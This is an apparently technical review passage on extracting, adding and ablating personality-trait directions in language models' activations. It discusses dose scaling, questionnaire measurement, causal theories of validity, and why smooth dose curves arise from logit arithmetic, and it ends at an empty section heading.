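# Adding and removing trait directions in language models as evidence that a trait causes their answers

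## How is a trait direction found, added and removed?

Large language models will fill in personality questionnaires, and their answers often resemble those of a person with a definite character, such as someone outgoing or cautious with money. Researchers look for a direction in a model's internal activations that separates text high in a trait from text low in it. While the model answers the questionnaire, they push its activations along that direction, or delete the part that lies along it, and observe how the answers change.

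Adding or removing a trait direction gives stronger evidence than a correlation, because the experimenter changes one thing inside the model and keeps the prompt fixed. The effect of that change is harder to interpret. The model's position along the direction may be what normally makes its answers and actions fit the trait, or the change may only make certain responses more likely, such as "agree" or the highest number on the scale. Questionnaire scores would move in either case, so the conclusion depends largely on how researchers obtain the direction, how strongly they add or remove it, and how they read the answers.

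### Tokens, layers and scores

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in the prompt, it keeps a list of numbers, often several thousand long, that passes through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model common in these experiments). Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. This running list is called the residual stream, and its values at one layer and one token are the activations there, written h. A list of n numbers is also a point in n-dimensional space, so h can be moved in a direction.

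After the last layer, the model converts the activations into a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. Exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials gives the probabilities. On a five-point questionnaire, only the tokens "1" to "5" matter much. The difference between the scores of two of them is the logit gap. If "4" has a score of 6.0 and "2" has a score of 4.5, the gap is 1.5, and "4" is e^1.5, or about 4.5, times as probable as "2".

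### Two ways to extract a direction

The commonest recipe subtracts one average from another. Chen and colleagues set out the best-known version in *Persona Vectors* (2025), and Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, goes through it step by step. The researcher supplies the name and a short description of a trait. A strong model writes pairs of system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation), one of each pair meant to bring the trait out and the other to suppress it. The model under study answers questions under both. The researcher averages the residual-stream activations over the tokens of each response, then over all the responses of each kind, and subtracts:

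v = (mean activation, high-trait responses) − (mean activation, low-trait responses)

Finding a trait direction takes little material. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) used five prompts for each pole and twenty questions, which gave 200 examples per trait, all read at layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) extracted vectors for 240 traits in a similar way and used a second model to remove responses that didn't show the requested character. In the persona-vector method, the researcher computes v at many layers and keeps the one from the layer where it steers most strongly. This favours directions that change the output, so a later report that the vector changed the output may partly reflect how the layer was chosen.

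If the high-trait responses are also longer, ruder or fuller of large numbers, the subtraction puts those differences into v along with the trait, so the choice of material matters a great deal. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, studied this choice by building directions for risk-taking in nine ways. Some came from instructions ("Take maximum risks"), some from descriptions of a daring person, and some from broad personality profiles that never mention risk. Two used no descriptive text. For one of these, the researchers showed the model 32 boards of a card game, ranked the boards by how many cards the model predicted it would turn over, and subtracted the average activation on the low half from that on the high half. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your LLM, Your Style*, took two directions from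 the same written scenarios, one from the tokens that give a motive for an action and one from the tokens that describe the action. A paper could call any of these "the risk direction", even though they were built from different material.

The second method is regression on trait scores. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, had Llama 3.3 70B answer a 50-item questionnaire in the role of each of 406 fictional characters, Tony Soprano among them. The questionnaire covers the Big Five, the standard set of broad personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, emotional stability (the opposite pole of neuroticism) and openness. Each character thus received five scores, along with a self-description in the character's voice. The researchers put the descriptions back into the prompt, asked ten ordinary questions, and recorded the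 activations. After averaging the activations of all characters who shared a score, they fitted

s = w·a + b

by least squares, where s is the trait score, a the averaged activation, and w the direction they wanted. The method uses the whole range of scores where the subtraction uses only two poles. The scores themselves are the model's own opinion of how extraverted Tony Soprano is, so the direction tracks the model's picture of the trait, which may or may not match a psychologist's.

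The two methods can give different directions. A difference in means points from the mean of one group to the mean of the other, so it includes every feature that differs between them on average. Regression gives more weight to features that predict the score reliably and less to those that vary a lot for other reasons. The length of v is a distance between activations, while the length of w is in score points per unit of activation.

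### Adding and removing

Let d be a trait direction rescaled to length one. Steering adds a multiple of it to the activations while the model runs:

h' = h + αd

α is the steering coefficient, and a negative value pushes toward the low end of the trait. A two-dimensional example has d = (1,0) and h = (3,2), where the first coordinate represents the trait and the second represents everything else. With α = 2, h + αd is (5,2).

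Researchers have steered models at different layers and tokens. Bas and Novak steered at a single layer. Kocielnik and colleagues steered at every second layer through the middle of the network and at every token. Frising and Balcells steered at all layers, but only at the last token of the input.

Ablation removes the component of h that lies along d. The dot product h·d (multiply matching coordinates and sum) gives the size of that component, which here is 3×1 + 2×0 = 3. Zero ablation subtracts all of it:

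h' = h − (h·d)d = (3,2) − 3(1,0) = (0,2)

Mean ablation subtracts only the departure from an average. With μ the mean activation over some reference text,

h' = h − ((h − μ)·d)d

If μ·d = 2.5, the activation differs from the mean by 3 − 2.5 = 0.5 along d, and mean ablation moves it to (2.5, 2). Zero ablation moves it six times as far, to a position the model's activations may never reach in ordinary use.

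Both formulas require d to have length one. If d were (2,0) instead of (1,0), the dot product would be 6 and the ablation formula would subtract (12,0). The result would be (−9,2), which has a large component in the direction opposite to d instead of none along d.

Later layers can restore what was removed at an earlier layer, so *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) applies zero ablation at all 80 layers of the model it studies. *Refit the Probe* (2026) applies the same formula at one target layer. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) uses mean ablation on a direction unrelated to personality, which separates English from Chinese text. Kocielnik and colleagues sometimes remove several directions together. They first convert the set into perpendicular unit vectors, then subtract the component along each.

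Addition preserves differences between prompts along d, while ablation removes them, at least at the layer where it is applied. Suppose a second prompt puts the model at (1,2). Steering with α = 2 moves the two prompts to (5,2) and (3,2). They are still two units apart, so later layers can respond to the difference. Zero ablation moves both to (0,2), and mean ablation moves both to (2.5,2).

### Why doses from different papers do not compare

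The dose is the strength of the addition. It can't be determined from the coefficient alone, so coefficients from different studies or models aren't directly comparable. Frising and Balcells found that answers stayed intelligible only up to a coefficient of 0.4, while Bas and Novak tried coefficients from 1 to 20. Liu and colleagues went as high as 160 in one model and stopped at 3 in another.

Activations differ greatly in size between models. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports their average length at the steered layer as about 1,577 in a Qwen model, 772 in a Gemma model and 35 in a Llama model. An added vector of length 10 is therefore 29% as long as the average activation in the Llama model, but 0.6% as long in the Qwen model. Activation size also changes with depth, so the same coefficient can be a different intervention at two layers of the same network,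 as *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) points out.

The other reason is that α multiplies different quantities across papers. According to *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), papers conventionally report raw units with no adjustment between models. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) instead sets the push as a fraction of each token's activation length. Kocielnik and colleagues use σ, the standard deviation of the projection h·d over a sample of text. They recompute σ for each task because activations vary differently at questionnaire tokens than at card-game tokens.

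The table uses α = 2 and the earlier example, h = (3,2), whose length is about 3.6. We assume the raw difference in means has length 1.5 and σ is 0.5.

| What α multiplies | Size of the push | Result | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| The unit vector d | 2 | (5, 2) | Liu and colleagues |
| The raw vector v | 3 | (6, 2) | Bas and Novak |
| d times the length of h | 7.2 | (10.2, 2) | *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* |
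| d times σ | 1 | (4, 2) | Kocielnik and colleagues |

Coefficients can be converted to a common scale when a paper reports enough detail. Liu and colleagues chose the strongest usable coefficients separately for each of seven models, and the raw values varied by a factor of about 50. After they divided each coefficient by the length of that model's raw difference in means, the values varied by less than a factor of two, with positive coefficients between 2.1 and 4.1 times that length.

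The standard deviation (σ) is probably the most useful unit for deciding whether a trait has moved, although it depends on which text the researcher samples. A push can be small compared with the whole activation and still move the model far outside its normal range along d, and only σ would show that. The number of steered layers also matters, whichever unit is used. When Kocielnik and colleagues steered roughly half as many layers, the effect fell to 61% of its former size.

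### Questionnaire items and their answers

Most questionnaires in this work consist of Likert items, short statements that the respondent rates on a scale, for example from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Agreement with a forward-keyed item indicates more of the trait, and agreement with a reverse-keyed item indicates less. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed (Meyer, Garcia and Wulff, 2026, *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*). Researchers score a reverse-keyed item on a five-point scale by replacing the rating x with 6 − x.

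Mixing normally scored and reverse-scored items is meant to expose response bias, a tendency to favour one end of the scale or one labelled option whatever the item says. A neurotic respondent might answer 5 to a normally scored neuroticism item and 1 to a reverse-scored one, and both answers score as 5. A respondent who agrees with everything answers 5 to both, which score as 5 and 1 and average to the midpoint. Meyer and colleagues apply the same idea to gambling choices by labelling the risky option "A" in some problems and "B" in others.

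The Big Five Inventory has 16 reverse-keyed items out of 44. DOSPERT, a common scale that asks how likely the respondent is to do each of 30 risky things, has none, so a tendency to pick high numbers looks like a willingness to take risks.

Researchers then measure the model's answer in one of several ways. One is to read the token probabilities instead of the written answer. For each Big Five item, Kocielnik and colleagues compute log P(4 or 5) − log P(1 or 2), leaving out the midpoint and flipping reverse-keyed items. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures how much steering changes the logit gap between two answers. These measures detect very small shifts and have no ceiling, but they can mislead when the model was unlikely to give any of the listed answers. On the Big Five items, nearly all the probability (a median of 0.999) fell on valid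 ratings, but in a game about how many times to pump up a balloon before it bursts, only about 4% fell on valid answers.

A forced-choice test requires the model to pick from fixed options. Frising and Balcells listed ten statements, five extraverted and five introverted, and asked the model to select the five that fitted it best. Liu and colleagues described a situation with two courses of action and had the model write "Choice: A" or "Choice: B". They kept unreadable replies in the total so that incoherent output would not be mistaken for a change in the model's choices.

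The third way is to let the model write freely and have another model grade the text. Bas and Novak had GPT-4.1 score each text from 0 to 100 separately for the trait, coherence and relevance to the question. A judge model can detect a trait in prose where no rating scale applies, but the score depends on the grading instructions and on how the judge model interprets the trait.

The same amount of steering can appear to have different effects under these methods. Suppose steering shrinks the earlier gap between "4" and "2" from 1.5 to 0.5. The token probabilities shift clearly toward "2", but a model that always gives its most likely answer still writes "4". A little more steering makes the gap negative, and the written answer changes to "2". This is why the model's forced-choice answers in Frising and Balcells's study changed in steps as the coefficient rose smoothly.

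## What would it take for a direction to realize a trait?

Steering can make a model agree more strongly with "I am the life of the party". One explanation is that steering made the model more extraverted, and its extraversion changed its answer. This explanation treats the questionnaire score as a measurement of something inside the model, but several weaker claims would fit much of the same evidence.

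### When a score measures something

Psychologists disagree about what makes a test valid. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden proposed in *The concept of validity* (2004) that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the scores. A thermometer is valid by this definition because changes in temperature change its reading.

On this view, a correlation between attribute and score is not enough. In *Causal complexity and psychological measurement*, Eronen (2024) defends a weaker version, in which the causal link is necessary but may not be sufficient. Eronen notes that a reliable correlation could also arise if the score caused the attribute, a third variable caused both, or the two overlapped in meaning. If a third variable causes both, the score is useful for predicting the attribute only until something else changes the attribute.

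Language models are particularly prone to a problem of overlap in meaning between the text used to extract a direction and the questionnaire used to test it. One direction that Kocielnik and colleagues tested came from a profile of someone "outgoing, energetic, sociable", and personality questionnaires ask about much the same qualities. They warn that extraction texts and questionnaire items may share features inside the model even when they share no wording. A higher score could then reflect this similarity rather than the trait.

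For a language model, the causal theory requires an internal state that varies with the model's extraversion and produces the variation in its answers. The model's position along a trait direction, h·d, is a candidate. The direction realizes the trait if this position ordinarily makes the model's answers and actions consistent with the trait. The direction does not realize the trait if the position affects answers only after a researcher has pushed it to a value no prompt would produce, or if it affects only what the model writes about itself.

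The claim that a direction realizes a trait is about one model at a time. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003), in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, argue that a causal account of differences between people does not automatically apply within one person. The same is true of models. Meyer and colleagues compared 56 models and traced most of the differences between them to response bias, but this does not show what changes when someone steers one of those models. A successful steering experiment on a Llama model also would not explain why it scores higher than a Qwen model.

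### What counts as a proper intervention

On the interventionist account of causation, X causes Y if some suitable intervention on X would change Y. *Causation and Manipulability*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates this with a barometer. The barometer's reading correlates with storms because air pressure affects both, but moving the dial by hand doesn't change the weather.

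"Suitable" is there to exclude cases like the placebo effect. A doctor gives patients a pill and they recover, but the drug in it may be inert and the recovery may come from being treated at all. The philosophers James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock therefore set four conditions:

- The intervention takes sole control of X, cutting off X's usual causes.
- It does not cause Y by a route that bypasses X.
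- Nothing that affects Y by such a route also causes the intervention.
- It leaves Y's other causes unchanged, apart from those on the path from X to Y.

In a steering experiment, the intervention is the addition of αd, Y is the model's answers, and X is supposed to be the trait. The researcher usually chooses α without regard to the prompt, so nothing in the prompt can be behind both the push and the answers. (A dose set as a fraction of each token's activation length is a partial exception, since the prompt then helps to set the size of the push.)

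Steering by addition does not take sole control, even of the position along d. The prompt still determines where the model starts, and the push only shifts it from there. Philosophers call such an intervention soft, and Eronen (2018), in *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions*, argues that interventions on human psychology are usually soft too. A researcher who wants full control can delete the component along d and put a chosen value c in its place:

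h' = h − (h·d)d + cd

Zero ablation is the case c = 0, and mean ablation is the case c = μ·d.

The difference matters for one of the results in Frising and Balcells. When the prompt also described an extraverted character, the answers matched the character at every steering coefficient, so steering had no observable effect. The description may have moved the model so far along d that steering made no difference, or it may have affected the answers by a route that does not involve d. Addition can't separate these explanations. If the answers still followed the description with the position along d fixed at c, the description would have to be acting by another route.

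The more serious problem is that an intervention may change several variables at once. Philosophers call such an intervention fat-handed. *The Theory Crisis in Psychology* (Eronen and Bringmann, 2021) gives the example of research on self-control. In some experiments, people resist eating something delicious and then attempt a second task that needs self-control. If they do worse on the second task, one theory holds that they have used up a limited supply of self-control. But resisting the food may also lower their motivation or make them angry, and either could hurt performance. The experimenter cannot change self-control alone and has no very good way to check what else changed.

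Steering is much more precise than a plate of cookies in that the researcher knows exactly which numbers changed and by how much. But it isolates the trait only if d contains nothing else. Suppose the first coordinate of a two-dimensional activation is the trait, the second is a preference for high numbers, and extraction yields d = (0.8, 0.6). A push with α = 5 adds (4, 3), which changes both the trait and the preference for high numbers, even though the activation moves only along d.

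Even without steering, a model's position along such a direction is ambiguous. Models at (5,0) and (2,4) both have h·d = 4, but the first model's position comes entirely from the trait, while more than half of the second's comes from the preference. *Well defined interventions and causal variable choice* describes the same problem with total cholesterol. It is a sum of HDL, which protects against heart disease, and LDL, which contributes to it, so two people with the same total can face quite different risks.

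Directions for different traits may also overlap. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) reports that Bhandari and colleagues found steering directions for the Big Five to be geometrically dependent. If two unit directions have a dot product of 0.5, moving a model's activations by 2 along the first also moves them by 1 along the second. Some of this overlap may reflect the traits themselves, since they also correlate in people. Even so, a researcher who steers such a model along its "extraversion" direction can't attribute the whole effect to extraversion.

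### The argument, premise by premise

The inference from a steering result to a trait can be written as follows.

1. Adding αd changes the model's answers.
2. The addition changed only the model's position along d.
3. The model's position along d is its level of the trait.
4. So the model's level of the trait causes its answers.

If a direction realizes a trait, adding it should change the model's answers, and experiments directly support this. Frising and Balcells found that their most reliable extraversion vector steadily shifted the model's selection of statements from one pole to the other, even though half of the ten statements came from an inventory not used to build the vector. Almost any push changes the answers somewhat, so Kocielnik and colleagues also steered each model with eight random directions at matched layers and doses. They counted a trait direction as effective only if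 it moved the answers the intended way and its effect was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the random average. They tested five directions, built from descriptions of risk-takers or from broad personality profiles, on four models and two questionnaires. The directions passed in 31 of the 40 combinations.

Adding αd to an activation h initially changes only its position along d and leaves every perpendicular component as it was. But models such as Llama-3.1-8B rescale activations to a standard size before each layer processes them, which changes the perpendicular components too. Suppose h = (3,2) and a researcher adds a large push, α = 20, along d = (1,0), giving (23,2). Rescaled to length one, the original activation is (0.83, 0.55) and the steered one is about (1.00, 0.09). The second coordinate has lost most of its influence on the next layer, even though the researcher didn't change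 it directly.

Steering can acceptably cause changes downstream, because a cause has to act through something and the interventionist conditions allow changes on the path from X to Y. But a steered model may reach its new answer by a path it never uses otherwise. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested this for steering toward a different answer on a task. They reasoned that if steering recreates the state the model naturally uses, the same change in answer should follow from copying in the natural activation from another run, or from a push no larger than the natural difference. Neither worked. Copying the activation at a single layer gave less than 2% of the gain from copying it at all the remaining layers. The steering vectors that worked were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in a Qwen model and 26 times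 as long in a Llama model.

These were two selected combinations of model and task, and neither concerned personality, so trait directions may well behave better. But the result shows that steering can succeed even when it puts the model in a state it never enters by itself. Studies of traits can guard against this by looking for effects at steering strengths within the model's normal range. Kocielnik and colleagues ran their main experiments at one standard deviation of the projection onto each direction, which is modest at any one layer, though they steered at many layers.

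A direction can also fail to realize a trait because the model's position along it never varies. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out that steering may act on activations that have the same value for every possible input. If every prompt put the model at exactly 3 along d, and pushing it to 8 made its answers extraverted, the push would cause the new answers. But the position along d couldn't explain why the unsteered model answered two prompts differently, because it would be 3 both times. On the causal theory of validity, a questionnaire would not measure that position in ordinary use.

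**The position along d is the trait.** Steering gives no direct evidence for this premise. The researcher named d after the trait in the extraction prompts, and would have given it the same name if it mainly encoded the tone of those prompts. Liu and colleagues point out that existing work takes directions from questionnaire prompts, trait descriptions or the final tokens of a response, so the directions might encode a pattern of behaviour or only the form in which the model expresses it. Kocielnik and colleagues tested directions built from instructions to take or avoid risk in a particular game. After they removed surface features, such as a preference for larger quantities, the directions kept only 32% of their effect on play.

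The trait may also not be a single thing that d could realize. Eronen discusses "impaired concentration", a symptom that clinicians rate as if it were one variable. Some patients mean that their mind goes blank, others that thoughts intrude, and others that they drift off topic. These phenomena have different causes and effects, so no single thing called "impaired concentration" causes the score. "Risk-taking" in a language model could likewise cover several different things. Kocielnik and colleagues obtained one direction from descriptions of daring people and another from the model's own choices in a game, and the two were nearly perpendicular.

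The weakest step in the argument is therefore the claim that a model's position along the direction is the trait. To support this claim, a researcher has to show that the direction has the effects a trait would have, and that the most likely alternatives would not have those effects.

### Five hypotheses about what a direction carries

The first hypothesis is that d carries a **disposition**, which is the claim that the direction realizes the trait.

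Alternatively, d may represent the model's **description of a kind of person**. Language models are trained on a lot of text about extraverts and can answer as one would. Under this hypothesis, steering makes the model describe itself as outgoing but has no general effect on how it acts. This is not sharply distinct from a disposition, since a model that plays an extravert in everything it does is hard to tell from an extraverted model. In practice, the two differ on tasks where the model has to make a decision but has no reason to describe anyone.

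The direction may carry **response bias**, or it may **promote certain tokens**, raising the scores of "5" or "party" wherever they could appear. These explanations overlap, because a preference for the option labelled "A" fits either. Reversing the labels on a rating scale can distinguish them. If 1 now means "strongly agree", a tendency to agree pushes the model toward "1", while a direction that promotes "5" still pushes it toward "5".

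The remaining possibility is **generic disturbance**, in which the push damages the computation and the answers change as they would under any push of that size. Any push probably causes some disturbance. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), expression of the trait rose and then fell as the coefficient increased, while coherence fell throughout.

The table gives the predictions for a push toward the high end of the trait. The ratings are raw, before reverse-scoring, and higher numbers mean more agreement.

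| What d carries | Forward-keyed items | Reverse-keyed items | Free text | Actions | After ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disposition | Ratings rise | Ratings fall | Shows the trait, whatever the topic | Shift in line with the trait | Answers and actions both become less trait-consistent |
| Description of a kind of person | Ratings rise | Ratings fall | Shows the trait, most clearly in self-description | Little change, unless the task invites role-play | Self-descriptions become less trait-consistent; actions mostly stay |
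| Response bias (toward agreement) | Ratings rise | Ratings rise | Little change, apart from more agreement | Change only if the bias happens to favour an option | The lean toward agreement shrinks; differences due to item content remain |
| Promotion of tokens (such as "5") | Ratings rise | Ratings rise | Favoured words appear, even where they fit badly | Change only if a favoured token stands for an action | Favoured tokens become less likely; little else changes |
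| Generic disturbance | No consistent direction | No consistent direction | Less coherent, with no particular trait | Erratic | About the same as removing a random direction |

The predictions about ablation are the least firm. A disposition could survive the removal of d if the model also represents that disposition elsewhere, and removing any direction that many computations use will do some damage. The entries for actions hold only if the high-trait action in the chosen task is not also the bigger number or the first option. In a game where taking more risk means naming a higher number, a direction that promotes high numbers should also produce "riskier" play.

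A result favours one hypothesis over another only if the two predict different results. Suppose ratings on forward-keyed items rise. Every hypothesis in the table except generic disturbance predicts this, so the rise is evidence against disturbance but barely helps determine whether d carries a disposition or a tendency to agree. This is true however large or statistically secure the rise is, so testing a thousand more forward-keyed items would not strengthen the case for identifying d with the trait.

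Suppose ratings on reverse-keyed items fall. For illustration, let the probability of this be 0.9 if d carries a disposition, 0.9 if it carries a description, and 0.1 if it carries response bias. Seeing the fall multiplies the odds of disposition against response bias by 0.9/0.1 = 9. It multiplies the odds of disposition against description by 0.9/0.9 = 1, leaving them unchanged. Changing those odds requires another kind of observation, most obviously of what the model does.

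In Frising and Balcells's forced-choice test, the model could select only five statements, so a tendency to agree with everything could not raise its score. The steady shift therefore counts against agreement bias, but not against the description hypothesis, because a model answering as an extraverted character would choose the same five statements.

More than one hypothesis can be true of the same direction. The vector (0.8, 0.6) in the earlier example combines a trait with a preference for high numbers. A direction might also work through the trait at a low dose and mainly through disturbance at a high one. So for a real direction, the useful question is often how much each component contributes to the effect at each dose.

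### If a trait is only a pattern of responses

Some psychologists would reject the causal theory. Hogan Assessments, a publisher of personality tests, argues that no anatomical or neurological structures correspond to the traits psychologists have proposed, so nobody can determine whether a test accurately measures an underlying trait. It suggests defining validity by prediction, so that a measure of sales performance is valid if it predicts sales performance. On this view, "extraversion" is a name for a reliable pattern in what someone says and does, and it is a mistake to look for something behind the pattern.

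The argument from missing structures is weaker for a language model than for a person. Researchers can record and change any of the model's activations, so if something inside it functions as a trait, they have a fair chance of finding it. But the reply does not depend on that argument, because one can hold that "extraverted" describes a pattern of behavior even in a system whose workings are fully known.

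Accepting this would change the conclusion of the steering argument. A pattern of answers can't cause the answers it consists of, so we would have to drop the claim that the trait causes the answers, along with the premise that identifies the position along d with the trait. It could still be true that the position along d produces the pattern. That is an ordinary causal claim about a mechanism, and it fits the definition of realizing a trait, which is about what makes answers and actions trait-consistent and doesn't assume a further inner trait.

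Nearly all the experimental work would still be needed. If extraversion is a pattern that runs through questionnaire answers, conversation and choices, then a direction that moves only the questionnaire answers has not produced extraversion, and neither has one that raises agreement with both forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items, because that is a different pattern. Researchers would still need to find out whether the model uses d when nobody is steering it. They could also test the predictive standard directly by checking whether a change in score caused by steering predicts a change in what the model does. For the directions that Kocielnik and colleagues built from trait descriptions, it did not.

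## Does a graded, levelling shift in answers show that a trait has moved?

Steering studies most often report a dose curve. As the researcher pushes harder along a direction meant to represent a trait such as extraversion, the model agrees more with statements that express the trait, until its agreement levels off. The arithmetic that turns a model's scores into probabilities can produce this shape even when the direction has nothing to do with extraversion, so the curve alone doesn't show that the model gradually became more extraverted, up to some limit.

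### Why almost any direction gives a smooth curve

Take a statement with two possible answers, "agree" and "disagree", and let g be the logit gap between them. The probability of agreeing is

P(agree) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g))

Suppose the gap is g₀ without steering, and each unit of dose adds a fixed amount s:

g = g₀ + αs

With g₀ = −1 and s = 0.5, the results are:

| Dose α | Logit gap g | P(agree) |
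|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.95 |

The probability rises smoothly and then flattens, although the gap grows by the same 0.5 per unit of dose. Raising the dose from 2 to 4 adds 23 percentage points, while raising it from 8 to 10 adds only 3. The curve's slope is s × P × (1 − P), where s is the gap's growth per unit of dose and P is the probability. The slope is largest at P = 0.5 and shrinks toward zero as P approaches 1.

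The derivation requires only that s isn't zero, so it holds whether or not d represents a trait. If the researcher steers just before the model computes its final scores, s is the dot product of d with the difference between two vectors, the one that gives "agree" its score and the one that gives "disagree" its score. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a randomly chosen d will practically never make that product exactly zero, so about half of all random directions would give a smoothly rising curve and the other half a smoothly falling one. The shape of the curve is therefore uninformative, but the size of s is informative when compared with that of control directions (random vectors of matched size, or vectors built without the trait content), because most random directions would have a small s.

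A five-point scale behaves in much the same way. Suppose all five ratings start equally likely, and each unit of dose raises the score of each rating by 0.25 relative to the one below it. At doses of 0, 2, 4 and 8, the average rating is 3.0, 3.9, 4.5 and 4.8. The probability of the rating "4" rises from 0.20 to 0.26, then falls to 0.23 and 0.12 as more of the probability shifts to "5".

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove a general version of this for a simplified language model. Their theory treats a concept as a set of tokens, such as the lowercase letters. As the dose increases, the probability of most tokens in the target set rises, peaks and then falls, while the probability of the whole set rises along an S-shaped curve. They checked the theory's predictions on eleven language models. The simplified model produces the S-curve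 even though it has only token probabilities and no dispositions.

Researchers usually steer in the middle of the network, and the later layers are nonlinear, so the amount s varies with the dose and the prompt. This hardly matters close to α = 0, because any smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough range. At larger doses the gap itself can bend, flatten or even turn back, which produces an inverted U.

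Rescaling activations between layers makes flattening especially likely. In the earlier example with h = (3,2) and d = (1,0), rescaling to length one gives a first coordinate of 0.83 without steering, and 0.93, 0.96 and 0.98 at doses of 2, 4 and 8. The coordinate can never exceed 1, so a logit gap that depends on it also levels off.

### When the scale runs out before the trait does

A model that already answers 5, the top of the scale, to every extraverted statement can't show any further increase. This ceiling is in the rating scale, so reaching it doesn't show that the model's internal level of extraversion has stopped rising.

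Comparing items with different starting points can help to show whether answers level off because they have reached the scale's ceiling or because the trait has stopped rising. With s = 0.5, an item with a starting gap of g₀ = −1 reaches even odds at a dose of 2, while one that starts at −5 needs a dose of 10. If only the ceiling is responsible, the harder item keeps moving after the easier one has flattened. If the trait stops rising at a dose of 4, the harder item's gap stops at −3 and the model never agrees with it more than about 5% of the time. Researchers can also avoid the ceiling by measuring the logit gap directly.

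Rescaling would make the gap stop growing at the same dose on every item, so even that pattern doesn't establish that the trait has reached a ceiling. A control direction that also changes the answers would be a useful comparison. If its effect levels off at a similar dose, rescaling is the likelier explanation.

### Steps, prompts and free text in the Big Five study

When Frising and Balcells gave Llama 3.3 70B a forced-choice test, its selections shifted from introverted to extraverted in unevenly spaced steps. The log-odds arithmetic explains the spacing, since each statement has its own starting gap. The model picks only five statements, so the number of extraverted ones can take only six values, and a monotonic curve over so few values is not hard to get.

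The result also depended on where the vector came from. Only the vector from activations averaged over the whole input prompt shifted the selections monotonically across the full range. A vector from the model's generated answers gave more gradual but less reliable changes. Neither vectors from the last token of the prompt nor directions of greatest variance, computed without the trait scores, steered reliably.

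The last-token vectors failed even though the same kind of direction worked well as a detector. When the researchers projected activations onto it, adjectives for the high and low ends of each trait separated cleanly. So a direction can carry a lot of information about a trait and still be a poor way to change the answers. Presumably a direction can also change the answers while carrying little information about the trait, and a dose curve can't rule that out.

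The researchers also applied the same vectors to free-text answers, in which the model named the primary colours, described a difficult decision or dealt with an unhappy customer. They saw minimal change when they inspected the texts, but had no numerical score for them. They point out that personality might show only subtly in such answers, or that the customer-service setting might have overridden it. The result is therefore weak evidence against a disposition, but the clear effect appeared only when the model chose from a short list of self-descriptions.

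Frising and Balcells conclude that explicit personality cues dominate the intervention, because steering had no visible effect when the prompt described an extraverted character. However, steering could have moved the logit gaps by its usual amount without changing any selections. If the description adds 6 to a gap and steering subtracts 2, the gap is still about 4 and the model still makes the extraverted choice roughly 98% of the time. Only the token probabilities would show whether steering still had an effect.

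### Steering as a constant added to the log-odds

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether prompts and steering add up in this way in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it would say statements that expressed a persona, such as a narcissist or someone who believes that life has no meaning. The prompt included up to 128 earlier questions with answers that fit the persona, and they also steered the model with a difference-in-means vector for that persona.

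Their account treats the model as weighing two hypotheses, the persona and everything else. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing evidence equal the prior odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence, so in logarithms the two add. The examples in the prompt supply evidence, and steering changes the prior:

log-odds of the persona = b + am + γN^k

Here b is the starting log-odds, m is the dose, a is the effect of one unit of dose, and N is the number of examples. The exponent k is less than 1 because each additional example has a smaller effect than the one before.

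The same push can change a model's answers by very different amounts depending on the prompt. Suppose b, the log-odds of answering as the persona without examples, is −4 and a push adds 2. With no examples, the push raises the probability of answering as the persona from 2% to 12%. With enough examples to add 3 to the log-odds, it raises the probability from 27% to 73%. A small change in dose can therefore change a model's behaviour abruptly. In the experiments with long prompts, behaviour was near its ceiling at every dose, which could explain the character-description result.

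The equation's predictions for doses left out of the fitting correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities, averaged across the five personas. The equation also predicted, with a correlation of 0.97, how many examples the model would need at a given dose before the persona's answer became the more likely one.

The good fit supports the equation as a description of how doses and prompts combine, but gives much less support to the claim that steering changes the model's belief in a persona. The equation has the same form as g = g₀ + αs, with the prompt's contribution included in g₀. Any direction that adds a constant to the log-odds would satisfy it, including one that only makes the relevant answer tokens more likely.

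Half the statements called for "Yes" as the persona's answer and half for "No", as in a questionnaire that mixes forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items. If every item starts at a gap of −1, a pull of 3 toward "Yes" gives probabilities of 0.88 and 0.02 for the persona's answer on the two halves. Their average is 0.45, up from 0.27. A pure "Yes" bias can therefore raise even a balanced average, but it can't push the average above one half while the gaps start below zero. It also couldn't change the number of examples at which the persona's answer becomes the more likely one. Steering did change that number, which counts against a pure "Yes" bias as the explanation.

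The researchers fitted the account to averages over many questions, and they report that it fits these averages better than it fits the raw data. It holds only over a moderate range of doses (−3 to 3 for the psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism personas, and −1.5 to 1.5 for the two nihilistic ones). Steering also had no clear effect in some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct.

### A nearly perfect curve for confidence

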